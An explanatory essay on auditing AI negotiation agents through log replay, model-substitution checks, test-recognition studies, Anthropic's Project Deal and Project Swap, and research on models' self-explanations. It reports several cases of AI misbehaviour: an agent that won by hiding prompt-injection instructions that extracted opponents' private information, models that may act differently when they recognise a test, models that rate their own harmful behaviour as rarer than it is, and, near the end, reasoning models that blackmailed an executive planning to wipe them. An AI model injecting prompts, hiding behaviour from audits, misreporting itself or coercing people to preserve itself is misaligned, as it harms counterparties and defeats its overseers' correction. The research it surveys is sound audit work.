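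The guarantee holds only for the same model, software build, type of chip and settings, so the log has to record all of them. The firm must also have used batch-invariant inference during the sale. If the investigator turns it on only for the replays, she will get the same answer 20 times, but the agent may have given a different one in the original batch. Twenty such runs at temperature 0 are one run repeated, so the 14 per cent bound doesn't apply to them.

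At ordinary temperatures, rounding matters much less for an acceptance curve, because its effect on the probabilities is far smaller than the variation from random sampling. It can still spoil a noise-fixed replay when two tokens have nearly equal totals.

### Restoring what the delegate knew

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, used a guessing game to show that a model keeps no hidden choice outside its text. Two open-weight models were told to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When they were later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. The models can't have been hiding different choices, because every run had the same text up to that point and therefore the same internal state. When the instructions named the secret option, the models gave it about 99.9 per cent of their answer probability.

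Likewise, if the bicycle delegate decided during the talks to stop at $880 but the log leaves out its notes, the restored delegate will have to decide again.

Shkolnikov's program shows how to restore a model's state without carrying over anything from earlier questions. It writes the transcript up to the chosen point, including the word "DONE", so nothing before that point depends on a random draw. It then runs the model over the transcript and saves the resulting internal state. For each question, it restores a separate copy, adds the question and reads the probabilities of the possible answers. An investigator could save the delegate's state after its $780 bid and restore a new copy for each final offer. If she reused one copy, the $870 offer and the delegate's reply to it would still be in its context when it answered the $890 offer.

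The delegate's surroundings are harder to restore. Suppose it searched for similar bicycles during the sale and found one in a shop for $870. If the shop has sold that bicycle by the time of the replay, the delegate will bargain as though the buyer has no alternative. Many systems also insert the current date into the prompt, so a seller's promise to hold a price "until Friday" may appear to have expired.

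Recording tools deal with this by saving what came in from outside. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a program that sits between the agent and the network, records every exchange with outside services, and later replays the run with no network access. The paper reports a perfect fidelity score of 1.0 over 250 replays of five kinds of task. But the recorded exchanges include the model's own replies, and agrepl's page describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution". The score therefore shows that the recording was complete enough to play back, but it is no evidence that a live model would give the same replies again.

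A negotiation replay needs the model to run live while everything else comes from the record. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that can do this. A developer marks each point where the agent calls the model, uses a tool or chooses what to do next, then decides which of those steps run again and which return their recorded results. In an experiment with simulated models, the tool reproduced every run exactly across 20 repetitions of a full playback. Chawla and Koul warn that a recorded step is faithful only if its result depends only on its recorded inputs, which may not be true of a step that reads a clock or a database.

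Once the model runs live, it may make requests in a different order than it did originally. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) points out that a tool that returns recorded answers in sequence will then give the wrong answers. The delegate might ask for shop prices and receive the buyer's calendar. It is better to match each request to a recorded answer by its content and the state of the session. Khatchadourian adds that the investigator needs a rule for requests that match no recorded answer. The investigator could stop those runs, but she should report how many she stopped, since the remaining runs will tend to be those that most resemble the original.

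Some tools restore the model's replies when they should restore the tool results. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder whose developers found in testing that its replays used stored model replies but sent tool requests to the real outside systems. A bicycle delegate replayed this way could message the seller again, or even pay him. According to Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in a later report on the recorder with the same title, *NovaFabric*, the current version also returns recorded tool results and stops if a run departs from the record.

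*Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduces these precautions to four conditions. The task, code and settings must stay the same, and the software around the model must respond the same way to the same inputs. The record must include every outside response and scheduling decision that affected the run, and the replay must check that a request matches before it returns a recorded result. The model itself need not be deterministic, so an investigator can meet all four conditions and still draw an acceptance curve from a live model.

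### Models that change or disappear

A complete log is of little use for replaying a negotiation if the model no longer exists. Seyedkazemi Ardebili writes that the weights of hosted models, and the rules that decide which model answers a request, can change without notice, so running an agent again later is a new experiment. A buyer who complains six months after the sale may be testing a different agent from the one that negotiated for her.

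A provider's promise to keep old versions helps the investigator only if it covers the exact weights, the software and settings that ran them, and permission for someone other than the firm to use them. A provider could keep its promise to archive a model without letting a buyer run it, or keep offering a model under the same name while changing the software that runs it. If the delegate uses an open-weight model, the buyer can avoid the problem by storing a copy herself.

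The firm could also make later changes easier to detect by running the delegate 20 times on each of a few fixed offers on the day of the sale and saving the results. If the delegate accepted $910 in five of 20 runs that day and in 14 of 20 six months later, the difference would be more than three standard errors, which would indicate that something had changed even if the version number was the same.

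### Detecting a substitute

A firm under investigation has a reason to run the replays on a model that bargains better than the one it sold. Replaying the unchanged log would reveal the substitution if the substitute kept refusing $850, but not if it accepted $850 and never went above $900.

Exact reproduction is a much stricter test. *reproducible agent trajectory* compares it to checking that a distributed program matches its public source code by rebuilding it. An outsider can repeat a reproducible run on another machine and detect a record that someone made up afterwards. With batch-invariant inference and saved random draws, a substitute agent would fail the test at the first token where it chose differently from the original.

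This requires the model's weights, which the firm may want to keep secret. The firm could instead publish a *hash*, a short code computed from the weights, at the time of the sale. An inspector bound to secrecy could later compute the hash of the model she is given and check that it matches. NovaFabric similarly seals its records with a signature and a timestamp. A seal can show that nobody has altered a record since it was sealed, but not that the firm recorded the right model.

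If exact reproduction isn't possible, the investigator can compare the probabilities that different models assign to the logged messages. Suppose the delegate wrote 200 tokens, and the original model gives each of them, on a geometric average, 10 per cent more probability than the substitute does. The original is then 1.1<sup>200</sup>, or about 190 million, times more likely to produce the whole text. Even if the firm supplies only the substitute, she can check whether it assigns much lower probability to the logged messages than to the messages it writes itself at the same points. The test is weaker if the substitute is closely related to the original, such as a version with a little extra training.

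A small difference between the replay and the original is not necessarily a sign of cheating. When Xin and colleagues recomputed token probabilities with the same model on standard software, only 1.0 to 47.7 per cent matched the original values bit for bit.

### Whether the delegate can recognise a replay

A delegate that suspected an audit might refuse the $910 it would have paid in a real sale, and the investigator would then miss the overspending. Current models have some ability to tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models classify 746 transcripts as coming from evaluations or real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The scores ran from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude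 Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, so models released since may do better.

These scores measure what a model can do when asked. They don't show that a delegate would consider the question while negotiating over a bicycle, or that it would change its bids if it did. But such suspicions can affect behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed models' safety-related behaviour.

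A replay gives the delegate fewer signs that it is being tested than an invented scenario does. In an unchanged replay, the delegate receives exactly the text it received in the sale, so it has no evidence that anything is different. If the model and settings are also the same, its probabilities must be the same apart from rounding, however good it is at spotting tests. In a replay with one edit, only the edit could reveal the test. "$870, final offer" is no stranger than "$850, final offer", and the rest of the conversation still has the real seller's spelling mistakes and changes of mind. Li and colleagues ask, among other things, whether an exchange seems to have emerged naturally, with informal phrasing and spontaneous follow-ups, and a genuine log is likely to meet that criterion.

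Running many altered copies is riskier because some of the alterations produce odd negotiations. The repetition itself isn't a problem, since a delegate with no memory of earlier runs can't notice it. Testing a wide range of prices will eventually produce a seller who comes down from $1,000 to $920 and then demands $1,000 as his final offer. Changes to the instructions can leave the delegate with earlier bids that no longer make sense, and a simulated seller may write too neatly. These oddities are most common in the replays that depart furthest from the log, so they could distort the ends of an acceptance curve while leaving the middle accurate.

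Using a newer model adds another clue, because the replacement delegate would be continuing a negotiation that another model had begun. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of real conversations with text from a different model, the transcripts still carried a detectable trace of the model that wrote the earlier messages.

An investigator can test her edits before relying on them. She mixes altered copies with genuine logs and asks the same model, in separate sessions, which ones look staged. If it does no better than guessing, the replayed agent is probably not behaving differently because it detects the edits. If it picks out the copies with a $1,000 final offer, she can stop using that price or make the negotiation leading to it more plausible. She has to leave the question out of the replays, since it would prompt the delegate to look for a test.

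### Comparing replays with real sales

A firm with many logs could test whether its replays reproduce the delegate that negotiated. It might take 1,000 negotiations and, in each, replay the delegate's answer to the seller's third offer 20 times with nothing changed. Suppose the replays predict 620 acceptances, but the delegate actually accepted 540 times. The standard deviation from chance is about 16 at most, so a gap of 80 would show that the replayed delegate differs from the original. The firm has to choose which answer to replay by its position in the negotiation. If it chose the last answer in every completed purchase, all the logged answers would be acceptances, and even a perfectly restored delegate would accept less often in the replays.

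Even if replays of unchanged logs match the original negotiations, replays with altered offers may be inaccurate, and only live sales with different offers can settle whether they are. A shop that sells bicycles through its own agent could choose at random whether to make each buyer's delegate a final offer of $890 or $910. The investigator would then change the price in the $890 logs to $910, replay them, and compare how often the delegates accept with how often they accepted in the sales where the shop really asked for $910. With about 400 negotiations in each group, she would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between the two acceptance rates.

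If the two acceptance rates agreed closely, she could treat replays of that delegate as good evidence about offers in this range. If they differed only when she changed the price, the delegate most likely recognised the edit, or the edited offer was inconsistent with the rest of the log. If they also differed on unchanged logs, that would suggest the replay was missing information or used a different model.

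## Whether the outcome follows the user's instructions or the model

A buyer who paid $850 for the bicycle may wonder whether she gave her delegate poor instructions or chose a model that negotiates poorly. An investigator who can run the delegate again can test both explanations by changing only one instruction or only the model, replaying the negotiation from the first turn, and comparing the outcomes.

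### How far the threshold follows the limit

For a spending limit, a convenient measure is *pass-through*, the change in the delegate's acceptance threshold divided by the change in the limit. With a limit of $900, the delegate accepts a final offer of $903 half the time. Suppose the investigator raises the limit to $1,000 and the 50 per cent point moves to $968 (an invented figure). Pass-through is then

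(968 − 903) / (1,000 − 900) = 65 per cent

If each midpoint has a standard error of $2.50, this estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If she had raised the limit by only $10, the standard error would have been ten times as large, so she should test limits that are far apart.

At 100 per cent, the threshold would move dollar for dollar with the limit the buyer typed, and at 0 the limit would have no effect. At 65 per cent, something else also partly determines the threshold, such as the seller's opening price or the model's estimate of a normal price for a used bicycle.

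Low pass-through is most dangerous for a buyer with a tight budget. If the same relationship held at a limit of $800, the delegate's midpoint would be $838, which is $38 more than she had allowed. Low pass-through also changes the advice in a counterfactual explanation. If pass-through were 100 per cent, a limit just under $847 would have made the delegate likely to refuse $850, but at 65 per cent she would have had to set the limit at about $818.

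Changing the user's limit can affect the delegate's threshold and the price she pays differently. She wants the threshold to follow her limit, so that the delegate doesn't lose a deal she would have been glad to have. But if a seller would take $850, she doesn't want the delegate to pay more just because it is allowed to spend $1,000.

A time-dependent delegate can't give her both, because its bids rise with its limit. If it concedes steadily, a limit $100 higher raises its bid by $50 halfway to the deadline. A delegate that matches the seller's price cuts would bid the same under either limit until its bids reached the lower one.

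### Why a changed instruction needs a run from the start

Editing the limit and replaying only the last turn shows how the limit affects the final answer when the earlier offers and replies stay the same. If this raises the midpoint from $903 to $955, while a replay from the first turn raises it to $968, then the edit adds $52 directly and another $13 by changing the earlier offers and replies.

A sale in Anthropic's Project Deal shows how early such changes can begin. A buyer's agent advertised that it was looking for a bicycle and had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent asked $75 for a folding bicycle in need of repair, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. If the buyer's budget had been $60, the advertisement would probably have been different, and the seller's agent might have asked for less or not replied at all. A replay that changed the budget only at the last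 turn would miss these earlier effects.

Rerunning a negotiation from the start requires a seller who can answer new bids. It also requires many runs, because Farzaneh and colleagues' method of holding noise fixed covers only single exchanges.

### Project Swap

Anthropic's Project Swap, published in September 2026, applied this design to whole markets. According to Clubic, 201 employees in six offices took part. Each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. An agent then pitched the book, haggled and made deals with other people's agents on an open trading floor. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) reports that half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to see that everyone got a book they liked.

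Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected the results more than the instructions did. On a scale from 0 to 1, ruthless agents scored about 0.02 higher than cooperative ones, while agents running on Opus, Anthropic's more powerful model, scored about 0.12 higher than those on Haiku, its cheapest.

According to Clubic, the score used Claude's own ranking of the books, so it measures how well an agent got what it believed its principal wanted. An agent that misunderstood its principal could score well by getting the wrong book. To check the agents' understanding, Anthropic asked participants to rank ten books themselves. The agent's ranking matched the person's on 61 per cent of pairs, or about 27 of the 45, compared with 22 or 23 for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short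 conversation, but with that many errors an agent could easily trade skilfully for a book its principal would not enjoy.

Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the participants. Instructions can tell an agent how to behave or what the user wants, but the comparison between ruthless and cooperative agents varied only the instructions about behavior. If missing information was the main problem, a user who explained her tastes more fully might have gained more than one who asked for tougher bargaining. Clubic's advice that users gain more from a powerful model than from careful instructions therefore goes beyond what the experiment tested. Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest testing whether an agent has understood its client, in addition to certification like the licensing exams for human brokers.

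The instructions also changed what the agents did, though average scores barely moved. Cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as ruthless ones, so a participant who received one might reasonably attribute that result to the instruction.

### Project Deal

The earlier experiment, Project Deal, used money and a wider range of goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The interviews took less than ten minutes, and the answers went into a separate system prompt for each agent. Each participant had $100 to spend.

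Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants exchanged goods according to one of the all-Opus markets, but didn't learn which of the four would count until the end. Comparing the copies is close to replaying the market from the first turn with only the model changed.

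Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, with an Opus seller in one and a Haiku seller in the other. Opus got $3.64 more for them on average. In an analysis of all 782 sales across the four markets that accounted for the model on each side, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

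In the most striking case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Each price came from a single run and would vary if the run were repeated, so the $27 gap doesn't show that the model was worth $27 to that seller. Early events can also widen such a gap. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several agents bid the price up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35.

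Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got roughly $6 more for their items, but in their interviews they had named asking prices about $26 higher than other sellers did. After Anthropic accounted for those asking prices, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining paid $0.56 more on average, a difference that was also well within the range of chance.

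This adjustment isolates the effect of tone, but an asking price is also an instruction. If the $26 difference in asking price accounted for the whole $6, each extra dollar asked raised the sale price by about 23 cents. This estimate is very rough because people also ask more for more valuable items. Still, Project Deal gives no reason to think the numbers in a user's instructions are unimportant.

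Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the participants chose their own instructions. People who wanted aggressive agents may have differed from the others in what they owned or how they described it. Anthropic also used Claude to identify from the interviews which participants had asked for aggression, and any mistakes would tend to hide a real effect of the instructions.

The results for aggressive instructions are also imprecise. If the instructions had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the buyers' $0.56 about 78 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.778). This implies a standard error of about $2, so the instructions might have led buyers to pay anywhere from around $3 less to $4 more. A $3 saving would be larger than the $2.45 that buyers gained from Opus. Aggressive instructions changed the chance of selling an item by an estimated 5.2 percentage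 points, close to the 6.6 points for Opus, and neither effect was statistically significant.

Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is in some tension with a 2025 paper in which Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's prompting strategies and demographic characteristics affect how their agents perform.

The participants had little sense of which model had represented them. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A user may therefore not know she got a poor deal until someone reruns the negotiation.

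### What an average leaves out

Together, the two projects are good evidence that, in these markets, a large difference between models mattered more than a request for tougher or friendlier bargaining. They don't show how a particular user would have fared with a different model or instruction.

An average gain of 0.02 could mean that ruthless instructions helped everyone slightly, or that they raised half the participants' scores by 0.20 and lowered the other half's by 0.16. In the second case, every participant would have a strong reason to care about the instruction. An investigator could detect such differences by re-running the same floor dozens of times and averaging each person's results separately.

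The size of each effect also depends on which alternatives the experimenters compared. Opus and Haiku were the strongest and smallest of Anthropic's models in Project Deal, so the gap between them is large. Two consecutive versions of Opus might differ far less. Asking for ruthlessness is a modest change to the instructions compared with raising a limit from $900 to $2,000. An experiment that compared similar models and very different limits could easily reverse which effect is larger, without either result being wrong.

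The benefit of a better model also depends on who else has one. When an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer in Project Deal, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents used Opus. The two groups may have traded different goods, so the buyer's model may not explain the whole gap. Still, to learn how a better model would change her own result, the bicycle buyer needs a replay that upgrades only her agent and keeps the seller's the same, because upgrading everyone's agent would measure a different effect.

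All the agents in both projects were Claude models, and the people they represented were Anthropic employees trading with colleagues. In Project Deal, some employees asked their agents to be nice because they were dealing with coworkers. Anthropic also says it didn't make the market especially competitive. A company's purchasing agent negotiating with a supplier might respond more to an order to bargain hard, or the supplier might punish it for doing so.

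Neither experiment tested what happens when a hard limit changes. Two leading models always stayed within their price limits in AgenticPay, which suggests that strong models treat a limit differently from a request about tone. A limit also has a different legal role. Clubic compares an AI agent's instructions to a mandate in French law, under which a human agent can't act outside the authority the principal gave. An agent that paid $910 against a $900 limit would exceed that authority, even if the instructions had little effect on average prices.

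According to Realtid, Anthropic has considered asking users to sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Such a document would help an investigator separate what the user authorised from wording that the firm's software added.

### A competition between prompts

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, took the opposite approach to Project Deal by keeping the model the same and letting 253 people from more than 50 countries write the instructions. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of 0.20 and negotiated against the others over a chair, a lease and a job offer. The paper reports about 120,000 negotiations, while later press accounts report more than 180,000.

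Instructions clearly mattered in this competition. Vaccaro and colleagues used results from a preliminary round to simulate contests of different sizes and see how often the same prompt would win. With 100 to 200 negotiations per agent, the same prompt typically won at least 95 per cent of the simulated contests. If the prompts had made no difference, the winner would have varied between contests.

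Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 score each prompt for how much it emphasised warmth. Agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often. In the lease and job negotiations, where the parties could trade concessions on different issues, they also earned more points overall. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents claimed more of the value.

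In the paper, warmth helped agents by preventing failed talks, but it came with worse terms when there was a deal. This result is more limited than the claim by Realtid, citing MIT Sloan, that warm agents consistently outperformed cold and ruthless ones. The tradeoff may also explain why ruthless agents came out slightly ahead in Project Swap. An agent on an open trading floor can approach someone else after a failed negotiation, so it loses less than an agent with only one possible partner.

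The contestants tested and revised whole strategies, and people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other respects. The competition therefore doesn't show that the bicycle buyer would have done better by adding a friendly sentence to her instructions. According to Clubic, one of the most effective agents used *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in its messages that made its opponents reveal private information, an advantage that had little to do with tone.

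The choice of model also favoured large prompt effects. Vaccaro and colleagues picked GPT-4o-mini and its settings partly because, in pilot tests, it followed instructions more faithfully than the other OpenAI models and settings they tried. How much an instruction matters therefore depends partly on the model, so a user can't assume that instructions that worked well with one delegate will work with another.

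### A replay that varies both

To settle the bicycle buyer's question, an investigator would have to vary the model and the instructions together, against the same seller each time. She could use two models, the original and a stronger one, and two limits, $900 and $1,000. This gives four combinations, and she might run each 100 times from the first turn. Here are some invented average prices, for the simple case where every run ends in a deal:

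| | Limit of $900 | Limit of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | $850 | $884 |
| Stronger model | $828 | $832 |

With the higher limit, the buyer pays $34 more under the original model but only $4 more under the stronger one. If prices vary between runs with a standard deviation of $30, each difference has a standard error of about $4, and the $30 gap between them has a standard error of $6. The gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, although the stronger model's $4 difference could be.

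With results like these, no single figure measures how much of the outcome is due to the instructions. Typing a limit of $1,000 and using the original model would together have saved the buyer $56. If the investigator changes the limit first, the limit accounts for $34 of the saving and the model for $22. If she changes the model first, the model accounts for $52 and the limit for $4. A firm defending its delegate would prefer the first order, and the buyer would prefer the second. Averaging the two gives $19 for the limit and $37 for the model, but the replays can't justify this convention for dividing responsibility.

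The table is easier to use for the buyer's next purchase. If she can't afford the stronger model, she should enter the lower limit. If she can, the limit hardly affects the price, and a higher one might save a deal she would otherwise lose.

Average prices can be misleading when some runs end without a deal, because a higher limit may add expensive deals to the average without making any of the others worse. The investigator should instead compare the buyer's gain, counting a failed run as zero. She has to calculate the gain from what the bicycle is worth to the buyer, whatever limit she sets for the test. If it is worth $900, a purchase at $940 under the $1,000 limit is a loss of $40.

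The investigator should also test several wordings of each instruction, as she did with the seller's last message. If rewording the limit changes the average price by $15, a $10 saving from "bargain hard" is poor evidence that the delegate responded to being told to be tough.

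## Whether the agent's own account can replace a replay

The bicycle buyer could skip these experiments and ask her delegate what it would have accepted. That takes one query, while the acceptance curve took 120 runs. She also wouldn't need a scripted seller or need to know how to restore a log.

The delegate's account might even contain information that an outside investigator lacks. The delegate would answer using the same weights it used when it accepted $850, and the restored log contains everything it had received at the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model further to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model's predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour, which suggests that the first model used information missing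 from those records.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers dispute this reading. They argue that a model is best at predicting the models most similar to it, and that it is most similar to itself. The buyer doesn't need to settle that dispute, because an accurate answer would be useful to her however the model arrived at it. But the price a model states can differ from the prices it accepts. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers about taxes showed a similar mismatch in Alexander and Kling's survey.

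### Naming a change that would flip the decision

A *self-generated counterfactual explanation* is a model's claim that a particular change to the input would have altered its decision. The model proposes the change itself, whereas in the auditing methods described earlier a search program finds it by testing the model. An experimenter can check the claim by giving the model the altered input in a fresh context (a new session with no trace of the earlier conversation).

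Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* using three yes-or-no predictions. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 from age and education, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its size and numbers of rooms and floors, and whether a patient had heart disease from four medical details. Each task had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible inputs, and the experimenters collected each model's answers to all of them. They therefore knew exactly where each model's answer switched between yes and no, and the test didn't depend on whether those answers were correct for real people or houses.

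They checked whether each proposed change was *valid*, meaning it flipped the model's decision, and *minimal*, meaning no smaller change would have done so. They measured the size of a change by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averaging the results. The *excess distance* is the size of the proposed change minus the size of the smallest one that works. An excess distance of 0.40 means the model overshot by 40 per cent of the distance between the two most different inputs.

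The seven models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. These are the results for five of them on house prices:

| Model | Any change: share valid | Excess distance | Smallest change: share valid | Excess distance when valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.38 | 19% | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 99.9% | 0.37 | 18% | 0.07 |
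| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 78% | 0.30 | 21% | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.41 | 10% | 0.01 |

When the models could propose any change, they mostly chose very large ones. Asked what would have put a house above $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house available in 46 per cent of cases, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When the prompt asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually proposed one that was too small to work. Across all models and tasks, they found the smallest sufficient change 3 per cent of the time when any change was allowed and 15 per cent of the time when asked for the smallest. No model exceeded 32 per cent on any task.

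The same trade-off applies to a price. Suppose the bicycle's price could be anywhere from $500 to $2,000. The delegate accepted $850, and its acceptance rate falls below half at about $903. It could truthfully tell the buyer "I would have refused $2,000", but she could have guessed that, and $2,000 is $1,097 above the threshold, or 73 per cent of the range. "I would have refused $860" would be informative if it were true, but the delegate accepts $860 almost every time. The buyer might wrongly conclude that it had nearly refused $850.

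Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the failures: that Llama's decisions were too unstable to predict, and that the arithmetic was too hard for the reasoning models. In the income task, 91 per cent of Llama's failed changes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The reasoning models picked the nearest of four options at least 98 per cent of the time.

A third explanation, that the model does not try to predict its own answer to the altered input, fits better. In 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces, it made no such attempt and wrote as though some other system would make the decision. Instructing it to imagine receiving each altered input in a new session raised the share of valid changes only from 21 to 23 per cent.

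A question about one price may be easier than these tasks, because a price is a single number and the models did best on income, which had only two features. But a negotiation also includes many pages of text that could affect the answer.

### Why the check needs a fresh context

If the delegate names a price it would have refused, offering it that price in the same conversation is a poor test of its account. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) show why in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* They gave seven open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, six sets of problems that included loan-style decisions, income predictions, film reviews and school maths. Each model answered a problem, rewrote it so that its answer would change to a specified target, and then answered the rewritten version.

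In one maths problem, a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds, and Llama 3.1 70B had to change the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed one weight from 2 pounds to 3, which made the correct answer 22. When given the changed problem in a fresh context, it answered 26.

On the maths problems, the models reached their own targets 0 to 13 per cent of the time in a fresh context and 17 to 86 per cent of the time when the earlier conversation remained visible. Mistral Small's rate rose the most, from 0 to 86 per cent. The conversation contained the target number, so a model could repeat it without solving the problem. On income predictions, Llama 3.3 70B rose from 67 to 99 per cent with the conversation visible. Sometimes the rate fell instead, as it did for the same model on the loan-style decisions, from 90 to 77 per cent.

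A delegate that has just told the buyer it would refuse $880 might refuse the offer to stay consistent. The investigator should therefore ask one restored copy of the delegate whether it would accept $880 and make the actual offer to another copy.

Edits that work equally often may not be equally informative. On the loan-style decisions, three models' edits each worked 84 per cent of the time, but they averaged 14, 23 and 30 per cent of the text's length. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues didn't calculate the smallest edit that would have worked, so even the 14 per cent average may be far larger than necessary.

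### Whether newer models know themselves better

Larger models do flip their own decisions more reliably. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on classifying film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. On film reviews, the success rate rose from 4 per cent for the smallest Llama to 89 per cent for the largest, and from 12 to 87 per cent for Qwen. Each doubling in size went with a gain of about 12 percentage points.

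This is consistent with the results of Mayne and colleagues, whose models also succeeded nearly every time when they could make any change. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, but they didn't find the smallest change that would have worked. Turning "dull" into "engaging" also makes a review positive for almost any reader, so a model can succeed without knowing much about its own decision boundary. The models were also older than a reader might expect from the 2026 publication date.

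Their results also show that an explanation can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. When they asked models to list the decisive words and then edit only those, the edits were smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked as important. But the edits didn't flip the decision more reliably, and for the larger models they generally flipped it less often. *LIBERTy* (2026) similarly reports that model-written counterfactuals score well when compared with human-written ones, because both come from the same editing habits, but fail when compared with texts produced by changing a known cause.

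The most direct evidence on current models comes from Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how often models behaved in certain ways across nine evaluations, such as giving up a correct answer under pressure or breaking a company's rules. They then asked the models to predict those rates. The 12 entries included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship:

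| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
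| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself were no better than its answers about AI agents in general. When predicting their own behaviour from a description, frontier models scored 0.02 higher than smaller ones, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.12 to 0.17. Frontier models may be slightly better at this, but Blandfort and Pawar found no sign of a large improvement.

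Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. On the six evaluations where a high rate was harmful, models working from a description estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. None of the evaluations involved bargaining, but a buyer who asks how often her delegate would exceed her limit should expect a similar bias. Getting the same answer each time wouldn't be reassuring, because the biased self-reports also changed little when Blandfort and Pawar repeated the questions.

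A record of past behaviour helped more, but the model that produced it was no better at reading it than another model. When a model used its own measured history to make predictions, they had a correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, given the same history, reached 0.28. The buyer could therefore show her delegate's acceptance table to another model, or read it herself, and expect to learn at least as much as she would by asking the delegate to interpret it.

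Models' accounts of their own decisions are more accurate on narrower questions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between products such as condos and refrigerators for 100 imaginary clients, each with random weights on five features. When later asked how heavily they had weighted each feature, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. Models without the training scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense couldn't have supplied the answers.

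A delegate might likewise be able to report that it cared more about price than delivery. But a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70 per cent of the variation in the weights unexplained, which is too much to estimate a price limit to within a few dollars. Blandfort and Pawar found that training models to describe themselves better improved narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour that the models were predicting, so a model could end up describing how it behaved before the training.

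### Whether a stated reason made a difference

Many delegates write out their reasoning before they reply, so the log may already contain an explanation. Suppose the bicycle delegate wrote "this exceeds my client's budget" and then refused $910. That sentence is not proof that the budget caused the refusal, because the delegate might have refused without writing it.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, developed a way to test this. They keep the reasoning up to the sentence in question, have the model write many new continuations, and compare the decisions. Because a model may drop an idea and express it again later, they also repeat the resampling until the idea no longer reappears, and count the attempts. Their main measure compares decisions in runs where the idea never appears with those in runs that contain the original sentence.

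The experimenters used a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes responded with blackmail, and their reasoning included sentences about the importance of their own survival. The experimenters took 20 such runs from each model and resampled 100 times at each sentence.

The self-preservation sentences were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts, and they had almost no effect on the decision. On average, the two sets of outcomes diverged by 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of about two to four percentage points in a two-way decision close to 50 per cent. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects. Macar and colleagues suggest that the talk of survival was mostly rationalisation, but they don't claim to have shown that self-preservation plays no part inside the models.

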